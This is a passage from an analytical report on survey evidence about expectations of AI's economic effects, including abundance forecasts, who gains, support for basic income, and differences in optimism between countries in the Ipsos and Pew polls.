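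Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found in 2026 that 52% of the economists on its panel expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, while 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. This survey covered different experts and a different period, so it can't be used to update Pew's 39%. It is still unknown whether the gap between AI experts and the public has changed since 2024.

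### How far either group agrees with the abundance forecasts

Saying AI will be good for the economy is a much weaker claim than predicting abundance. An expert who thinks AI will raise annual growth from 2% to 2.5% counts towards Pew's 69%, as does one who thinks it will make nearly everyone rich. Almost anyone who expects plentiful goods and income should also call AI good for the economy, so no more than about 69% of the experts and 21% of the public are likely to have agreed with an abundance forecast in 2024. The true shares were probably much lower. Only 22% of the experts and 6% of the public thought it highly likely that AI would make people happier.

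In Karger and colleagues' forecasts, the median AI expert expected the economy to grow by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s if AI progressed rapidly. That is below Amodei's range, which starts at 10%. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% growth, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. A minority of experts agreed with Amodei about the speed of growth, predicting rates well above 10%.

The economists' forecasts were low, although on average they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even the moderate scenario includes AI that can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. The economists expected the economic effects to arrive slowly, as those of electricity and personal computers did, and they cited shortages of energy and chips and an ageing population. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they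 had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed on how soon it would arrive. An economist could therefore accept much of what Hassabis or Altman predicts about AI and still reject the abundance forecast.

None of these surveys included a question about abundance. Pew measured whether respondents expected a positive or negative effect, and Karger and colleagues measured how large an effect respondents expected on the whole economy. A forecast of abundance also depends on who receives the gains, and pollsters have mostly asked about that in separate surveys.

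### Who people expect to gain

In June 2026, Ipsos asked 1,533 working or job-seeking Americans aged 18 to 75 who would benefit from the widespread use of AI at work. The Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor describes as a liberal group, commissioned the poll. Ipsos drew the sample from its probability-based panel, and the margin of error was 2.7 points. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) gives these results:

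| Who will benefit from AI at work | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Only business owners and executives | 16 |
| Mostly business owners and executives | 35 |
| Owners, executives and workers equally | 27 |
| Mostly or only workers | 6 |
| No one | 14 |
| Skipped the question | 3 |

*AI at Work* (2026), a summary by the poll's sponsor, Groundwork Collaborative, contrasts the 51% of respondents who expect owners and executives to gain most from AI with the 6% who expect workers to. The comparison is accurate, and the answer options treated the two sides evenly, but a third of respondents thought workers would gain at least as much as owners and executives.

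The 35% who answered "mostly" owners and executives could still believe in abundance, because the question was about who would get the gains, not how large they would be. If AI made everyone three times richer and shareholders 50 times richer, "mostly owners" would be the right answer. The answers of the 30% who said "only" owners or "no one" are much harder to reconcile with a forecast of abundance. But the question was about AI in the workplace, so even these respondents might expect to gain from AI as patients or shoppers.

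Another question in the poll offered only two answers. Two-thirds (67%) said AI would make the worker experience worse "by eliminating jobs" and adding pressure to produce more, while 30% said it would improve work by freeing up time from repetitive tasks. Someone who expected both job losses and less drudgery had to pick one, so the 67% probably overstates how many people see no upside. Respondents were less negative about their own line of work, where 36% said AI was having a positive impact and 28% a negative one. Only 6% of employed respondents expected AI to replace them.

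Workers with higher incomes and more education are more likely to expect to gain from AI. Semafor reported that four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) found that nearly half of workers with a college degree expected AI to help them and improve their jobs, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. Yet richer and poorer workers were about equally likely to say that AI would make work worse in the economy as a whole, so better-paid workers seem to expect to fare better than workers in general.

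Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, a running summary of its polls, reports that half of Americans think AI will increase income inequality and that nearly three in four want the government to act against job losses from AI. Economists also largely expect inequality to grow. The richest tenth of US households held about 71% of the country's wealth in 2023. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' study expected that, if AI progresses rapidly, this share would reach 80% by 2050, a level last seen in 1939.

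### Sharing the gains, and trust in the people promising them

Musk's version of abundance relies on government cheques, and support for that kind of policy is mixed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 47.9% of the public respondents supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and 57.1% supported a government job guarantee. Among economists, 37.4% supported a basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee, while 71.8% favoured retraining. The economists expected a basic income to lower labour force participation by about two percentage points.

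The public's preference for guaranteed jobs over guaranteed income fits poorly with forecasts of a world where work is optional. People may value work for more than the pay, or they may trust a job to last longer than income payments. But the sample wasn't random and a basic income is usually modest, so the results don't show how many Americans would accept the "universal high income" that Musk describes.

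Americans also have little confidence in the people making these forecasts. In a November 2026 Pew survey, 33% of US adults had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about (Ludwig 2026, *Key finding*). The question covered the whole technology industry and named no AI company. In an August 2026 survey, young people were suspicious of leading AI figures, and nearly half expected AI to harm their careers (TechRadar, *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*).

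Many of these people may still believe the forecasts about the technology and doubt only that its owners will share the gains. That would fit the Ipsos results, in which far more people expected the gains to go to owners than expected no gains at all. The government could share them out instead, but in 2024 Pew Research Center found that 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Confidence in its ability to tax AI companies and send out cheques could be higher, since it already runs large programmes of that sort.

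## How expectations differ between countries

Americans are unusually wary of AI, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. The broadest comparison is Ipsos's annual survey, the AI Monitor. For the fifth edition, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. On average, 32% expected AI to improve their country's economy in the next three to five years, and 25% expected it to do harm. More people expected AI to harm the job market (40%) than to improve it (29%). These figures are averages of the national results, not weighted by population, so Singapore counts as much as India.

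People in Asia and Latin America are generally much more positive about AI than people in Europe and North America, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). The table shows five countries from the previous year's Monitor, for which Ipsos (2025) interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Ipsos left China out of that report.

| 2025 survey | Economy better (%) | Economy worse (%) | Job market better (%) | Job market worse (%) | AI likely to replace own job within five years (%) |
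|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 54 | 14 | 51 | 19 | 74 |
| India | 49 | 21 | 48 | 21 | 55 |
| South Korea | 29 | 26 | 14 | 53 | 34 |
| United States | 28 | 33 | 20 | 43 | 26 |
| Canada | 20 | 29 | 15 | 50 | 19 |
| Country average | 34 | 23 | 31 | 35 | 36 |

In most countries, hope for the economy and hope for the job market go together, but South Korea is the exception. By 2026, 39% of South Koreans expected AI to improve the economy, but only 14% expected it to improve the job market. So at least 25% of South Koreans (39 − 14), nearly two-thirds of those hopeful about the economy, expected AI to improve the economy but not the job market. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 8% for the United States in 2025 and 1% for India.

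South Korea may be a special case because it makes much of the world's memory chips, so the AI boom brings in export income there whether or not it creates many jobs. The Monitor has no question that would test this explanation. In 2025, South Korea was the only one of the 30 countries where more workers expected AI to make their own job worse (28%) than better (18%).

### Workers who expect AI to replace them

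Countries where more people expect a better economy also tend to have more people who expect AI to replace their job. In the 2025 national figures, the correlation between the two shares was 0.89, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect straight line. In the 2026 Monitor, 58% in India and 52% in China thought AI would probably replace their job within five years, compared with 25% in the United States.

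This correlation is between countries, so it doesn't show that the same individuals hold both views. It also depends heavily on which countries are included. Ipsos considers its 2025 samples representative of the general adult population under 75 in 17 countries, mostly rich ones, and there the correlation is only 0.36, which could easily be due to chance. In the other 13 countries, it is 0.81.

People who expect AI to replace their jobs may still be optimistic about it. In Thailand, 74% thought AI was likely to replace their current job, yet 60% of workers expected AI to make their job better and only 8% expected it to make it worse. If both questions went to the same workers, at least 34% of them (74 + 60 − 100) said that AI would both replace and improve their job. Since these answers make little sense together if "replace" means unemployment, many Thais probably took it to mean that AI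 would do most of their present tasks while they moved on to something else. In the United States, where fewer people expected replacement, 16% expected their job to get worse, twice the Thai share.

When many people in a country expect AI to replace them in their jobs, this may mostly reflect how much they expect AI to do. People who think AI will change little will predict neither a boom nor the loss of their own jobs, and they seem to be more common in Europe. In 2025, only 14% of Swedes expected AI to replace them, and only 21% expected it to help the economy.

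### Changes since 2025

The average share of people expecting AI to help the economy fell from 36% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), to 34% in 2025 and 32% in 2026. The share expecting AI to worsen the job market rose more sharply, from 35% to 40% in the last year. Sampling error on an average of 30 countries is only about a point, so both changes are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the list of countries varies from year to year, and China, whose people are among the most optimistic, has returned to it. Adding a country 35 points above the rest raises an average of 32 countries by about one point, so China's return probably hid a little of the decline.

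Individual countries are harder to judge. Ipsos interviews only about 500 people in many of them and puts the uncertainty on each result at 5 points, so the uncertainty on a change between two years is about 7 points. South Korea's rise from 29% to 39% on the economy is larger than that. But the figure was 34% in both 2023 and 2024, so perhaps half of the rise was a recovery from an unusually low result.

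Economic optimism fell in Indonesia, Mexico, Thailand and Singapore between 2025 and 2026. A one-year fall of less than 7 points could be noise, but earlier results help show whether it is part of a longer decline.

| Expecting AI to improve the economy (%) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 58 | 54 | 49 |
| Thailand | 62 | 53 | 54 |
| Mexico | 48 | 50 | 43 |
| Singapore | 50 | 52 | 57 |

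Indonesia has the clearest decline. It had already lost 9 points by 2025 and fell again in 2026, its third fall in a row. Thailand's total fall since 2023 is also larger than chance would usually produce, although most of it came in 2024. Mexico's result fell 7 points from 2024 to 2025, the most that chance would usually produce, and the latest fall takes the total past that limit. In Singapore, however, optimism had been rising, and the 2026 fall undid at least part of the gain.

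Optimism rose in China, but the published 2025 Monitor has no Chinese result for comparison. India's results for 2025 and 2026 are not comparable either, because Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face in 2025 and surveyed people online in 2026. The apparent rise in Indians expecting to lose their job to AI, from 55% to 58%, may therefore reflect only a different kind of respondent.

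Some of the decline may have little to do with AI. In July, Ipsos (2026) reported that consumer confidence had fallen since the turn of the year, and said a war had added to existing caution. If confidence was already falling by late March, people may have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on the economy because they were more pessimistic about the economy in general. This explanation fits the results on the economy better than those on jobs. General pessimism should have worsened both, but the average share expecting AI to harm the economy rose by only two points, while the share expecting harm to the job market rose by five.

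### Who is in the samples

The most serious objection to the global pattern is that the optimistic countries also have the least representative samples. In China, India and 13 other countries, the people Ipsos surveyed in 2026 were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. In 2025, the eleven countries most hopeful about AI's effect on the economy all had samples of this kind. On average, 26% of people expected AI to help the economy in the 17 countries with representative samples, compared with 44% in the other 13.

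The bias almost certainly makes the results look more optimistic. In the 2026 Monitor, people with higher incomes were the most positive and least nervous about AI. Ipsos also found that 70% of higher-income workers said AI had saved them time at work, compared with 54% of those on low incomes.

The sampling bias seems more likely to exaggerate a real difference than to create one. Suppose the Indonesian sample represents the better-connected half of the country's adults. For the gap to disappear, the true 2025 figure would have to be 26% instead of 49%, which means only 3% of the other half could have expected AI to help the economy. If the sample represents just a third of adults, the figure for everyone else would have to be about 15%. This is conceivable, because people who have barely heard of AI may have no opinion about its economic effects.

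Another survey, which Ipsos (2026) conducted for Google in 21 countries in September and October 2025, shows how unusual these respondents can be. Google sells AI products and has an interest in the results. In the survey, 83% of Indian respondents had used generative AI in the past year, compared with 40% of American respondents. The Indian figure can't represent the whole country, because a large part of the population is not online. Part of the gap also comes from the American sample, since the United States was the only country where Ipsos used a probability-based panel. In Canada, where it used opt-in sources, the figure was 52%.

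The choice of panel seems to matter less for attitudes, though. In the same survey, 66% of Americans and 65% of Canadians were mostly or entirely concerned about AI rather than excited. Opinion may differ between the two countries, but these similar results give no sign that Americans look gloomier only because Ipsos recruited them differently.

A study of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar divide in the use of AI at work. According to Stanford HAI, more than 80% of respondents in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, which suggests that they don't arise only because the samples differ in those respects. But a graduate who joins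 an online panel in Lagos may still differ from other Nigerian graduates in income, type of job and interest in technology.

Stanford HAI also points to data on whole populations, in which AI adoption rises with national income. The Melbourne study found nearly the reverse, but it covered only employees. The two could both be right, because a small group of office workers can use AI heavily in a country where most people never do. If so, the survey reflects those offices fairly well but is a poor guide to the country as a whole.

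Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) has better samples but a less specific question. It surveyed national samples in 25 countries by telephone, face to face and online. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, a share matched only in Italy, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India. India's low concern is therefore not just a product of online panels, although some Indians may be unconcerned because they know little about AI.

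### Where the surveys conflict

Italy's place in Pew's results is surprising given its result in Ipsos's Monitor. Only 44% of Italians told Ipsos in 2025 that AI products made them nervous, one of the lower figures, compared with 64% of Americans. In the Google survey, Italians were evenly split between excitement and concern. Pew's national samples are probably more reliable than opt-in ones, but the questions also differ. Pew asked which feeling was stronger, while Ipsos asked about each separately, which can produce odd-looking pairs of results. In India in 2025, for example, 65% said AI products made them excited and 65% said they made them nervous.

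The two surveys' results conflict more on jobs. Respondents to the Google survey chose between AI at work creating jobs and ultimately helping workers, and AI eliminating jobs and ultimately hurting them. On average across the 21 countries, they split 50% to 50%. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% in South Korea and Japan chose job creation, while 67% in the United States and 68% in Canada chose elimination. The North American results are roughly consistent with the Monitor, but the Korean and Japanese results are not, since only 14% of South Koreans and 20% of Japanese had told Ipsos a few months earlier that AI would improve the job market.

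The lack of a middle answer could explain the result in Japan. In the Monitor, 39% of Japanese respondents expected the job market to stay the same and only 24% expected it to get worse, so a majority could have leaned towards job creation when they had to choose. It can't explain the result in South Korea, where 53% expected the job market to get worse, leaving at most 47% who could have chosen job creation. Opinion might have changed over the summer, but in the 2026 Monitor the share of South Koreans who expected the job market to improve was again 14%. Stanford's report may be wrong here, because the chart beside this claim shows the answers to a different question, on whether to put innovation or regulation first.

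In the Google tables, about 69% of South Koreans said that AI was having a positive effect on "the way we work" and 10% a negative one, compared with 46% and 25% of Americans. People can hold this positive view and still be pessimistic about the job market, since AI can make work easier for those who keep their jobs.

Global results are much more pessimistic when the question is worded differently. *Is Your Boss an Algorithm?* (Ipsos iSay, 2026) reports that 67% of respondents to the Ipsos Predictions survey for 2026 expected AI to lead to widespread job losses in their country. The AI Monitor's 40% is probably lower partly because some people who expect widespread losses also expect enough new jobs to offset them.

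### Why countries differ

Trust in government is the explanation with the most data behind it. In 2025 Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% of Americans did, which Ipsos suggested could explain some of the nervousness there. Trust was 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 32% in Japan. Across the 30 countries, the correlation between trust and economic optimism about AI is 0.86, so differences in trust statistically account for about three-quarters of the variation in optimism (0.86² ≈ 0.74).

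The link between trust in government and optimism about AI is weaker among the 17 countries with representative samples, where the correlation falls to 0.60 and trust accounts for only about a third of the variation. Several countries also fit this pattern poorly. Americans had the least trust of all but were more hopeful about the economy than Canadians, of whom 40% trusted their government. South Koreans were below average on trust, at 46%, but among the most excited about AI products, at 69%.

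Even where trust in government and economic optimism go together, trust may not be the cause. People who think their country is doing well may give favourable answers about both its government and its economic future. Reported trust also depends on the question. Stanford HAI notes that 44% of Americans told Pew in 2025 that they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, while 31% told Ipsos that they trusted it to do so responsibly.

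The 2026 Monitor suggests more broadly that people welcome AI where they want their country to change and resist it where they want to protect the status quo. This would explain why most people in Thailand expected AI to replace their job but hardly any expected to be worse off. It also fits the general contrast between middle-income countries and rich ones. Singapore fits less well, because it is one of the richest countries in the world and its people were the most hopeful about AI's economic effects in 2025. The explanation also risks being circular if enthusiasm for AI is the main evidence that a country wants change. A fairer test would be to ask people, before mentioning AI, how much they want their country to change, and then check whether their answers predict their views of AI.

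Income growth may matter in some countries, but it can't explain the pattern by itself. People whose living standards have risen quickly might expect the next technology to raise them further. India and Indonesia fit this, with fast growth and high expectations, as do Italy and Japan, with slow growth and low expectations. But incomes per person have barely grown in South Africa or Mexico over the past decade, and 45% and 43% of respondents there expected AI to help the economy. In Poland, where incomes have grown much faster, only 32% did.

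Ipsos considered the median age of each country's population and ruled it out as the main cause of the differences. In 2025 it found that excitement about AI tended to be highest in the countries where people most expected it to help their economy. That does not explain why Singaporeans expect so much more economic benefit than Canadians do.
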